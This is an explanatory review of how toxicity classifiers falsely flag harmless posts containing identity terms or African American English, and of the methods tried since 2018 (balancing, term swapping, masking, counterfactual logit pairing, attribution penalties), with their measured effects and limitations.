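# Methods for reducing identity-term and dialect false positives in toxicity classifiers, and how well they have worked

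## Why harmless posts are flagged and how the error is measured

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text for abuse, hate or rudeness. Website operators use the scores to remove posts, rank them, or queue them for human moderators. These classifiers tend to flag harmless posts more often when the posts contain an identity term, meaning a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "black". They do the same to posts in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that is common among, but not limited to, African Americans. Moderation based on these scores can therefore suppress harmless posts by some of the people it is meant to protect.

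Since 2018, researchers have tried to reduce these false positives by adding or swapping training examples, hiding identity terms from the model, training it against a second model that detects dialect, weighting some examples more heavily, and telling annotators which dialect they are reading. Whether these methods worked depends on where the error comes from, and judging them requires a measure that does not improve when the error only moves elsewhere.

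### Two causes

Developers build a classifier by collecting posts, having people label each one as abusive or harmless, and fitting a model whose scores match the labels. The simplest models give each word a weight and add up the weights of the words in a post. A word that occurs mostly in abusive posts gets a high weight, which raises the score of every later post containing it, including harmless ones. Neural networks also take in the surrounding words, so they could in principle distinguish an insult from a plain statement. But if the training data contain few harmless uses of a word, a network can treat the word itself as abusive with almost no increase in its training error.

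In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and found that it gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Their annotators had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly one comment in ten was toxic, those figures imply that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) counted them directly in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* and found that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of the whole dataset.

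A classifier trained on a skewed sample can learn to treat a word as a sign of toxicity even if every label is correct, because the sample contains too few harmless uses of the word. Dataset builders often make the skew worse. Abuse is a small share of what people post, so they search for it by keyword, and the keywords bring in posts from some communities more than others. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes a Twitter dataset whose builders started from thousands of terms in a crowdsourced hate-speech lexicon. African American English (AAE) was over-represented in the dataset because Twitter users wrote the terms associated with AAE speakers more often than the other terms in the lexicon.

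Label bias is a different fault, in which annotators systematically give harmless posts the wrong label. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) reports a high correlation between signals of AAE and annotators' perceptions of toxicity, which models tend to amplify. The two faults can occur together. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, attributes a model's false associations with particular words to both.

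Skewed samples and label bias need different remedies. Adding harmless examples can correct a skewed sample, but more examples labelled by the same annotators will only repeat a label bias. Label bias can also distort the measurement of error, a problem that is easier to overlook. If annotators have wrongly labelled a harmless AAE post as abusive, a classifier that flags it is scored as correct, while a better classifier that lets it through is scored as missing abuse. Test results can therefore understate false positives and make a classifier that reduces them look worse.

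Dixon and colleagues point out that the same model bias can harm different people depending on how a site uses the scores. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, a model that scores comments containing "gay" too high harms people who use the word. If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and publish each one as they clear it, harmless comments containing the word may appear sooner than others.

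### Error rates and rankings

Most of the research measures error with two rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of abusive posts that it misses. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a post.

To compare the rates across identity terms, Dixon and colleagues wrote a template test. They slotted about fifty identity terms into short sentences, some harmless ("I am" plus the term) and some abusive ("I hate all" plus the term). This gave 77,000 examples, half of them toxic, with labels that nobody could reasonably dispute. They then summed up the unevenness in a single number:

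False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test set, FPRₜ is the rate on sentences containing the term t, and the sum runs over all terms. The false negative equality difference uses FNR in place of FPR. A value of zero means every term has the same error rate.

The number is convenient but crude. It is a sum, so it tends to grow with the list of terms, and results from lists of different lengths are not comparable. It uses absolute distances, so a term that the model flags too rarely adds as much as one that it flags too often. It also doesn't measure accuracy. Zhang and colleagues note that a model which gives every text the same answer scores a perfect zero on both equality differences. Its FPR, for example, is 100% for every term if it flags everything and 0% if it flags nothing. A more likely problem in practice is that a model can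 improve its equality difference just by flagging less, without having learned anything about identity terms.

Equality differences also need a threshold, and many operators use the scores directly, to sort posts. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore built their measures on the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless post scores lower than a randomly chosen abusive one. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is what chance would give. They divided the test data into a subgroup, the posts that refer to a given identity, and a background, all the rest, and computed three versions:

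- Subgroup AUC compares harmless and abusive posts within the subgroup. A low value means that the model cannot tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless posts from the subgroup with abusive posts from the background. A low value points to false positives on the subgroup.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares abusive posts from the subgroup with harmless posts from the background. A low value points to false negatives on the subgroup.

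Another metric, the average equality gap, compares the scores of subgroup and background posts, separately for harmless and abusive posts. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither group's posts tend to score higher.

Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to two versions of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, the Google unit where they worked. Jigsaw had trained the later version with extra harmless examples to reduce identity-term bias. On the template test, the early version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "gay", so it separated abusive from harmless sentences containing the word almost perfectly. But its BPSN AUC was only 0.57, because in 43% of pairs it scored a harmless sentence with "gay" above an abusive sentence without it. The later version was much better by BPSN AUC, which rose to 0.84, but hardly better by the average equality gap for harmless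 sentences, which went from 0.48 to 0.47. A harmless sentence with "gay" still outscored a harmless background sentence in about 97% of pairs.

They also assembled 1.8 million real comments with human toxicity labels, 450,000 of them also labeled for the identities mentioned. Both versions showed more bias on these comments than on the templates. The later version did better on short comments, where Jigsaw had concentrated its extra data, but the two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths. With real comments, the measures depend on reliable human labels, and Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are not always reliable. They collected many ratings per comment to reduce the problem, which helps cancel out individual carelessness but not a prejudice that most of the raters share.

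Pinned AUC, an older measure that still appears in the literature, should be interpreted with some caution. It is the AUC calculated on a mix of equal numbers of examples from the subgroup and from the full test data. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that the result shifts with the proportion of toxic examples in the subgroup. When half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" were deleted from the template test, the early Perspective model's pinned AUC for the word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed. The three newer AUC measures avoid this distortion.

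### Guessing the dialect of a post

Dialect is harder to find in a text than identity terms, and tweets are not labelled for it, so most studies of dialect bias rely on a dialect estimator, a model that guesses the dialect from the words. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor introduced the usual one in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They took 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million users in the United States had sent in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the percentages of non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census block group it was sent from, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. They then averaged these percentages over all of a user's tweets.

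Next they fitted a topic model with four topics, one for each demographic category. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities. The model is set up so that users draw on the four lists in roughly the demographic proportions of their neighbourhood, but individual tweets can deviate. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore be rated unlikely to be AAE if its words are typical of other places. The model gives each tweet a set of proportions, which later researchers treat as probabilities. For example, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) sometimes uses the probability itself and sometimes assigns each tweet to its most probable dialect. The comparison group is usually white-aligned English, which the same model infers from tweets sent from mostly white areas.

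There is decent evidence that the estimator detects AAE-like language. Of 31 spellings that linguists had tied to AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as probable under the African-American topic as under the others. Three well-known AAE grammatical constructions, including the habitual "be" in "I be tripping", were roughly 9 to 14 times as frequent in tweets from users the model aligned with that topic as in white-aligned tweets.

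The AAE score is a much weaker guide to an author's race. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a "rough proxy", and they set by hand the parameter that controls how closely language must follow neighbourhood. Not all African Americans use AAE, and some people who use it are not African American. AAE also varies by region, gender and migration history. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion-recognition software, stresses this variation and restricts itself to Los Angeles. Studies that keep only users with a consistently high AAE score, as Davidson and colleagues did, may exclude people who switch between varieties.

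The measurement may also be circular. Davidson and colleagues found one reclaimed form of a racial slur about fifteen times as often in their black-aligned tweets as in their white-aligned ones. If the estimator uses such words to recognise AAE, and the toxicity classifier uses them to recognise abuse, some of the measured gap comes from the overlap. The estimator's ordinary mistakes probably shrink the gap, because mixing the two groups up at random dilutes any difference between them. The estimator alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

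One check is to ask people their race or ethnicity. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) did this in a survey and collected the respondents' tweets (*User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*), but Garg and colleagues counted only 374 non-Hispanic Black participants among the 4,132. Most figures on dialect bias therefore measure how classifiers treat certain patterns of words, and only indirectly how they treat Black authors.

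### Reducing a disparity and moving it

An invented example shows how a smaller gap can mislead. Groups A and B each write 1,000 harmless and 100 abusive posts. The filter flags 200 harmless posts from A and 50 from B, so their false positive rates are 20% and 5%, a gap of 15 percentage points. (With two groups of equal size, the false positive equality difference is also 15 points.) A third group, C, writes the same mix of posts and also has 50 harmless posts flagged, but nobody measures its false positive rate. The filter misses 20 abusive posts in each group. Each of four alternative changes to the filter reduces the gap between A and B to 3 points.

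| Invented filter | Harmless posts flagged, A | Harmless posts flagged, B | Harmless posts flagged, C | Abusive posts missed, per group | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 15 points |
| Fewer flags on A | 80 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 3 points |
| More flags on B | 200 | 170 | 50 | 20 | 3 points |
| More missed abuse | 40 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 3 points |
| New error on C | 80 | 50 | 170 | 20 | 3 points |

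Only the filter that flags fewer of A's posts without getting worse in any other way has reduced the disparity. Flagging more of B's posts blocks another 120 harmless posts and does not help A. The filter that misses more abuse in effect applies a higher threshold to everyone. It flags fewer harmless posts in every group, but it lets through three times as much abuse, and a harmless post from A is still four times as likely to be flagged as one from B. An operator may have good reasons to want a more lenient filter, but that is a change of policy and does not make the classifier fairer to A. In the last row, A has 120 fewer wrong flags and C has 120 more, so the total across the three groups is still 300. Testing only A and B would not distinguish this filter from the one that improved.

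Garg and colleagues found a result similar to the last row when they re-ran a method that replaces listed words in the training data with more general ones, such as "muslim" and "woman" with "being". They measured how far the model's toxicity probability for each word on its own was from an acceptable level. The average distance fell from 0.027 to 0 for the original words but rose from 0.002 to 0.016 for the replacements. The new bias was smaller than the old one, but a test of only the original words would have shown no bias at all.

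### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Even a careful developer cannot equalise everything. An operator might reasonably want a flag to mean the same thing for every group, so that the same share of flagged posts is really abusive. That share is the precision, or positive predictive value (PPV). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of risk scores for criminal defendants, gives an equation that ties precision to the two error rates and to the base rate p, here the share of a group's posts that carry an abusive label:

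FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates, a classifier with equal precision and equal FNRs on both must have unequal FPRs. In the comments that Borkan and colleagues collected, annotators labelled 8.00% of all comments toxic, but 28.38% of those that referred to homosexuality. According to the equation, a hypothetical classifier with a precision of 80% and an FNR of 20% on both sets would have an FPR of 1.7% for comments in general and 7.9% for comments that refer to homosexuality. To equalize the FPRs, the developer has to give up equal precision or equal FNRs.

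Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their examples came from criminal justice, advertising and medicine. Applied to abuse detection, their three conditions are that a given score corresponds to the same probability of abuse in each group, that harmless posts have the same average score in each group, and that abusive posts do too. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates of abuse, and they can nearly hold only if one of those situations nearly holds. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) presents this trade-off as a choice stakeholders have to make, because no algorithm can remove it.

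Some philosophers argue against equal FPRs as a measure of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) does so with criminal risk scores as its main case. Toxicity filters raise an additional difficulty because the base rate in the equation is how often posts are labeled toxic, rather than how often they are toxic. Skewed sampling or biased annotators can inflate that rate for one group. A developer who then accepts a higher FPR for that group as a mathematical necessity may be reproducing the original error.

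Template tests avoid the conflict because every identity term appears in the same mix of harmless and abusive sentences. Zhang and colleagues proved that when identity does not predict the label, as in these templates, a model with equal error rates across groups also has equal precision and flags the same share of each group's texts. Real posts may not be balanced this way, and a classifier that passes every fairness test on templates will usually fail at least one of them on data where the share labelled abusive differs between groups.

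## 2018 to 2020: balancing, swapping and masking identity terms

Researchers who first tried to reduce these false positives attributed them to skewed training data and did not question the annotators' labels. If most training comments containing "gay" are abusive, for example, a classifier may learn to flag harmless comments that contain the word. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried adding harmless comments that contain such terms, copying existing comments and swapping in other identity terms, hiding the terms from the model, and penalising the model for relying on them. All four methods start from a list of identity terms, and when researchers also tested terms outside the list, the methods helped much less with those.

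### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues started with 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and a hand-made list of 51 identity terms. They compared how often each term occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. "Queer" appeared in 0.30% of toxic comments but 0.06% of all comments. The figures for "homosexual" were 0.80% and 0.20%. But "atheist" and "heterosexual" were slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall.

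For the most skewed terms, they added harmless text until texts containing the term were toxic as often as texts in the dataset overall. They did this separately for each range of comment length because toxic comments tend to be short and their model, a convolutional neural network, was sensitive to length. If all the added texts had been long, the model could have learned that "gay" is harmless in long texts but kept misclassifying harmless short ones.

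Harmless comments with these terms were scarce, so Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, less than 4% of the training data. They presumed the passages were harmless, and 99.5% of the 1,000 they checked were. They also trained a control version with 4,620 random Wikipedia article passages to test whether any extra harmless text would have had the same effect. They trained each version ten times and set each model's threshold where its false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments.

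| Training data | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments only | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| Random passages added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| Balancing passages added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

On the templates, balancing reduced the false positive equality difference by 29%, while adding random passages slightly increased it, so the choice of passages mattered. Balancing also reduced the false negative equality difference. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

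The published equality differences probably add up all ten runs, because some exceed 51, the maximum for a sum of 51 distances between rates. If so, balancing reduced the typical distance between a term's FPR and the overall FPR from about 14.5 percentage points to 10.4, which left most of the disparity in place.

A template test also can't show how many harmless comments by real users the new model would stop flagging. It uses the same terms that the developers have just balanced, in very short sentences that they wrote themselves. Borkan and colleagues later found that extra harmless examples had improved Perspective mainly on short comments, which most resemble templates.

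The wording of the test sentences also affects the scores. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took five templates from a later version of Dixon's test and wrote 43 variants with much the same meaning, for example by changing "is a" to "can be described as a". With the new wording, the same classifier's false positive equality difference fell 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, and its false negative equality difference rose 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77. Rewording alone therefore changed the false positive measure almost as much as Dixon's remedy had. Dixon's result still stands, since all three versions of the model were tested on the same sentences, but other sentences might have shown a noticeably larger or smaller improvement.

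In *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019) replicated the method on a different task, with less clear results. They trained a classifier on 4,000 tweets, listed twelve words for women, and added harmless tweets from another hate-speech dataset. On their templates, the false positive equality difference fell from 17.49 to 8.80, a larger relative improvement than Dixon's. But adding the same number of random tweets lowered it to 12.18, so about three-fifths of the improvement did not depend on balancing.

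A likely reason is that Nozza and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 for every model. Extra harmless examples of any kind tend to lower scores, so fewer texts cross the threshold. Consistent with this, their corrected models missed more misogyny. Dixon and colleagues had reset the threshold for each model, which removes much of this effect. Balancing still clearly beat random tweets on one measure in Nozza's test, cutting the false negative equality difference from 20.64 to 12.42, whereas random tweets raised it to 26.90. A summary score that combines several AUCs and needs no threshold barely changed, from 0.594 to 0.595.

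Balancing also depends on finding suitable harmless text, a step that later researchers avoided by weighting the existing examples instead.

### Swapping gender terms

Swapping identity terms needs no outside text either. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, used 18,000 tweets that other researchers had collected by searching for terms such as "feminazi". A third of the tweets were labelled sexist. Words for women were over-represented in the sexist tweets, and a classifier trained on the full dataset could label "You are a good woman" sexist.

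Park and colleagues swapped male and female terms in the training tweets and added the swapped copies to the original data. Each female term then occurs as often in sexist tweets as its male counterpart, so which of the two appears no longer helps predict the label.

They compared this with two other methods. The first started from word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes. The second used another dataset, 60,000 tweets labelled abusive or harmless, on which the same kinds of model had shown almost no gender gap. They trained a model on this larger dataset, replaced its final layer, and then continued training on the sexist tweets at a slower rate.

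The test was a set of 1,152 template sentences in pairs that differed only in gender. These are the results for one of their three network designs, a gated recurrent network:

| Correction | AUC on tweets | AUC on templates | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.254 | 0.301 |
| Debiased embeddings | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.270 | 0.274 |
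| Gender swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Swapping and debiased embeddings | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Larger dataset first | 0.874 | 0.761 | 0.181 | 0.241 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.059 | 0.081 |

Most of the reduction in bias came from swapping. Debiased embeddings alone made the false positive equality difference worse in all three designs. Combining them with swapping nearly closed the gap, but the AUC on the templates was still only 0.667, not far above chance, so the model made many errors, at almost equal rates for men and women. Training on the larger dataset first clearly improved accuracy on the templates but left much of the gap in place. Only the combination of all three methods did well on both accuracy and the gap.

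The combination also reduced accuracy on the tweets the most, although part of that drop may be misleading. The test tweets came from the same skewed collection as the training tweets, so a model that treats "woman" as a sign of sexism scores higher on them. Although the training used two datasets, Park and colleagues tested the corrected models only on the sexist tweets and the templates. Their results therefore don't show whether the corrected models would flag fewer harmless posts about women on another website.

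### Masking, swapped copies and paired scores

Gender terms come in convenient pairs, but most identity terms have many possible counterparts. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, extended swapping to a list of 50 terms and compared it with two alternatives. Their uncorrected classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They call a classifier counterfactually fair if, for every text x and every version x′ with its identity terms exchanged, the two scores differ by no more than a chosen tolerance:

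|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

This condition applies to pairs of texts, while equality differences compare error rates across groups of texts, so a model can do well on either one and badly on the other.

The simplest of the three methods was masking, which replaces every listed term with one neutral token. The token shows that a comment mentions an identity but not which one, so two texts that differ only in a masked term must get the same score. The second method, counterfactual augmentation, adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped and keeps the original labels, but it does not directly require the model to score a comment and its copies equally.

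Counterfactual logit pairing builds that requirement into the training. A classifier of this kind first computes a number of any size, the logit g(x), and then converts it into a probability f(x) between 0 and 1. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

Loss = Σₓ J(f(x), y) + λ Σₓ E|g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the usual penalty for predicting the label y badly. The second sum adds, over the same comments, the average distance (E) between a comment's logit and the logits of its swapped versions. In practice, Garg, Perot and colleagues drew one random swap per comment to save computation. The multiplier λ sets how heavily training weights equal scores against accuracy. When λ is zero, the result is an ordinary classifier.

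They trained on Wikipedia comments and measured fairness on comments from a different internet forum. They used 35 of the terms in training and held out 12. Their main measure was the average change in a harmless comment's score after a swap, for comments of up to about ten words. They also computed the average difference between pairs of identity terms in FPR and in true positive rate (the share of toxic comments that the model catches).

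| Method | Score change, 35 trained terms | Score change, 12 held-out terms | FPR gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

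On the trained terms, masking and strong logit pairing removed nearly all of the difference. Augmentation did little, and on harmless template sentences it increased the average difference from 0.180 to 0.226. On the held-out terms, masking had practically no effect because it only hides words on the list. The strongest pairing reduced the difference by about a sixth, so all of these methods would have done little for a group whose name the developers forgot to include.

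Equal scores can also be equally bad, as the scores of individual sentences show:

| Sentence | No correction | Augmentation | Masking | Logit pairing, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
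| Some people are Christian (held-out term) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected model flags only the first of these sentences, while the masked model flags the first four. Masking lowered the score for "gay" from 0.98 to 0.61, still above the threshold, and raised the score for "straight" from 0.02 to 0.61. Because "Christian" was not on the training list, masking also widened the gap between the sentence about Jewish people and the lower-scoring one about Christians, from 0.24 to 0.45. The neutral token had picked up the bad associations of all the terms it replaced, and scored 0.54 on its own. Under the strongest pairing, single identity terms scored 0.12 on average.

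These are only five very short sentences. On real comments containing the trained terms, Garg, Perot and colleagues found that the methods that reduced the score changes most were better at recognising harmless comments but worse at recognising toxic ones. Masking and strong pairing roughly halved the gap in false positive rates between terms, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 0.082 to 0.114 with masking and 0.112 with the strongest pairing. The overall AUC did not reflect these changes, staying between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

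Some of the lost detection follows from the aim of keeping scores unchanged when identity terms are swapped, because some swaps should change the score. "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg, Perot and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They compared the model trained with the strongest pairing to the uncorrected model and found 83 toxic comments that only the uncorrected model caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The pairing model caught 20 toxic comments that the uncorrected model missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual.

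Asymmetry thus accounts for about a third of the new misses. Many of the other 56 may have occurred because pairing had lowered the scores of the identity terms themselves. With the threshold still at 0.5, comments containing those terms were less likely to be flagged, whether or not they were toxic.

Garg, Perot and colleagues tried to protect the asymmetric cases by pairing only harmless comments, since most swapped versions of a harmless comment should also be harmless. But the training also affected toxic comments, which they had not paired. The average score change when a term was swapped in those comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The model had learned almost the same internal representation for all the trained terms, and it used that representation in toxic comments as well.

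A longer list of terms could cover more of the held-out groups, but extending the list automatically can add doubtful pairs. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (2022), Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues at LinkedIn extended ten known pairs by searching for words with similar embeddings. Their examples of possible pairs include father–mother, but also guy–wife and trump–hillary, and they left checking which pairs are valid to future work.

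With the longer list and their strongest pairing, the average score change on a set of Wikipedia comments fell from 0.0084 to 0.0008. The model also caught fewer of the toxic comments, 73.3% instead of 82.7%, while the share of harmless comments it passed rose only from 92.6% to 94.6%. Wadhwa and colleagues correctly concluded that their methods did not harm overall accuracy, which rose from 91.7% to 92.5%. Most of the test comments were harmless, so a small gain on them outweighed a large loss on the toxic ones.

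### Penalising reliance on the word alone

Masking removes information that a classifier sometimes needs. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, using posts from Gab, a social network with a large far-right following. They picked 25 identity terms that a simple word-weighting classifier relied on heavily. As they removed more of these terms from the data, the classifier flagged fewer harmless news articles but also became worse at detecting hate speech.

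Their alternative keeps the words and penalises the model for treating a word as evidence of hate by itself. To do this they had to measure how much a word contributes to a score. Suppose a post contains the word "black". A language model replaces the words near it with plausible alternatives, and the classifier scores the result with "black" in place and again with "black" blanked out. The difference between the two scores, averaged over many replacements, is the word's importance φ(w). Training then minimises

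Loss = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

where L′ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over the identity terms in the post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the nearby words vary, an effect that depends on one particular combination should mostly average out of φ(w) and escape the penalty. In principle the model can still learn that a group's name beside a dehumanising phrase is hateful.

Kennedy and colleagues tested this on 12,500 New York Times articles containing the 25 terms in equal numbers. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so they counted any flag as a false positive. Their classifier was BERT, a pretrained language model, trained further on the Gab posts. It flagged 22.2% of the articles and caught 66.8% of the hateful posts in a separate Gab test set. With the identity terms removed, it flagged only 10.2% of the articles but caught only 60.1%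 of the hateful posts. With the penalty at α = 1, it flagged 9.9% of the articles and caught 69.4% of the hateful posts. A weaker penalty, with α = 0.1, gave the best overall detection on Gab but left 16.8% of the articles flagged.

This is better evidence than a template test, because news articles are real text and differ from the training posts. The model also didn't miss more hate speech on Gab in exchange for fewer false positives on news. But the stronger penalty lowered precision on the Gab test posts from 69.9% to 64.3%. By a rough calculation, the model flagged about 12% of the harmless Gab posts instead of 9%, so the penalty may have replaced some false positives on news articles with new ones on social-media posts. Kennedy and colleagues also gave no results by identity term, so it is unclear whether error rates for different groups became more similar.

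The words the penalised model relied on also suggest a mixed result. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the importance ranking, while words that fit dehumanising language, such as "poisoned" and "infection", rose. But "stayed" rose too, by 5,606 places, as did "ought". Neither word has an obvious connection with hate, so the model may have replaced its old accidental cues with new ones.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiments, mostly with the original code. The table gives the percentage of news articles flagged in each study, for models trained on Gab posts and on sentences from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. The Stormfront tests used ten identity terms and 5,000 articles.

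| Training data | Method | Articles flagged, original study | Articles flagged, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | No correction | 22.2% | 29.5% |
| Gab | Terms removed | 10.2% | 15.7% |
| Gab | Penalty, α = 0.1 | 16.8% | 25.4% |
| Stormfront | No correction | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| Stormfront | Terms removed | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Stormfront | Penalty, α = 1 | 4.6% | 9.1% |

On Gab, the penalty again reduced false positives, by 4 points compared with 5 in the original study, but results in both studies varied by about 5 points between runs. On Stormfront, the improvement disappeared. Purohit and colleagues count the Stormfront claim as reproduced, although their own figures for the news articles do not support this. They did not report rerunning the stronger penalty on Gab, which had provided the original study's best evidence against simply removing the terms, so that evidence comes from a single set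 of experiments.

### Which swaps should keep the label

Logit pairing works with any set of swaps, so developers could leave out the asymmetric ones if they could recognise them. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) proposed using a language model for this, and Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) developed the method further in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*. The language model estimates how likely each sentence is, and the method applies logit pairing only to swaps that are at least as likely as the original. If a swap makes the sentence less likely, the original may rest on a stereotype about the group it names. In a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, for example, "Hispanics" should be an acceptable replacement and "women" should not.

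The filter is far from precise. When human annotators, who also wrote the paper, chose the better of two swaps, their choice matched the language model's 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers trained with the filter still did well. On Gab posts, their F1 score (a combined measure of precision and the share of hate speech caught) was 73.3, the same as without any correction, compared with 71.2 for masking and 70.0 for pairing only harmless posts. On harmless New York Times sentences, the filter reduced the standard deviation of the false positive measure across groups from 6.6 to 2.4. Masking reduced it to 2.5, while pairing only harmless posts raised it to 7.7.

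On Stormfront the filter reduced the same spread from 11.5 to 2.0 and raised F1 from 78.5 to 82.0. But when Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues replaced identity terms with random words, which don't make sensible counterfactuals, the spread was 1.6 and F1 was 80.6. Most of the improvement on Stormfront therefore can't come from choosing the swaps carefully. The choice mattered more on Gab, where random words lowered F1 to 66.5. The filter also failed to stop logit pairing from affecting stereotyped sentences. In a separate set of such sentences, the average difference between logits fell from 2.22 to 0.75, although the method is meant to allow a difference there. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count that fall as a gain in fairness.

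Another approach is to ask people which texts deserve the same treatment. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) generated pairs of comments by swapping words from a list, training a model to rewrite mentions of groups, and prompting GPT-3, an early large language model. It then asked crowdworkers whether a moderator should treat the two comments in a pair alike. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) also used a language model to write counterfactuals, because word lists and templates ignore grammar, context and indirect references to a group.

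For simple word swaps between male and female, Christian and Muslim, or black and white, a majority of the crowdworkers wanted equal treatment in 97.5% of pairs. This fell to 78.8% in a random sample from the whole pool, which included swaps across categories such as gender and religion. The crowdworkers often rejected equal treatment when a sentence addressed a group directly. For example, "You boys don't go fishing ... do you?" is a harmless question about vacations, but replacing "boys" with "Hindus" can make it read as mockery. A list of stereotypes would not catch this, because the difference comes from using the group's name to address someone.

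Dorner and colleagues also tested how well pairing on one kind of swap carries over to others. They trained a classifier with pairing on swaps among the 50 terms that Garg, Perot and colleagues had used. It gave both comments the same label in 98.3% of test pairs of that kind, up from 78.4% without pairing. The share rose from 81.3% to 89.1% for swaps from a much longer word list, and from 76.7% to 86.3% for comments rewritten by the model. The benefit carried over better than it had to the earlier held-out terms, but the comparison is loose because the longer list probably contained many of the original 50 terms.

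Human judgements were less useful for removing bad pairs from the training data. Dorner and colleagues trained a second model on the crowdworkers' answers and used it to filter the pool. The toxicity classifier's accuracy did not change, and its consistency on pairs that people had approved rose only from 96.5% to 97.4%, within the margin of error. The filter caught less than a third of the pairs that the crowdworkers rejected, and most of the pool was already valid. Other researchers took the more expensive option of having people write the counterfactuals.

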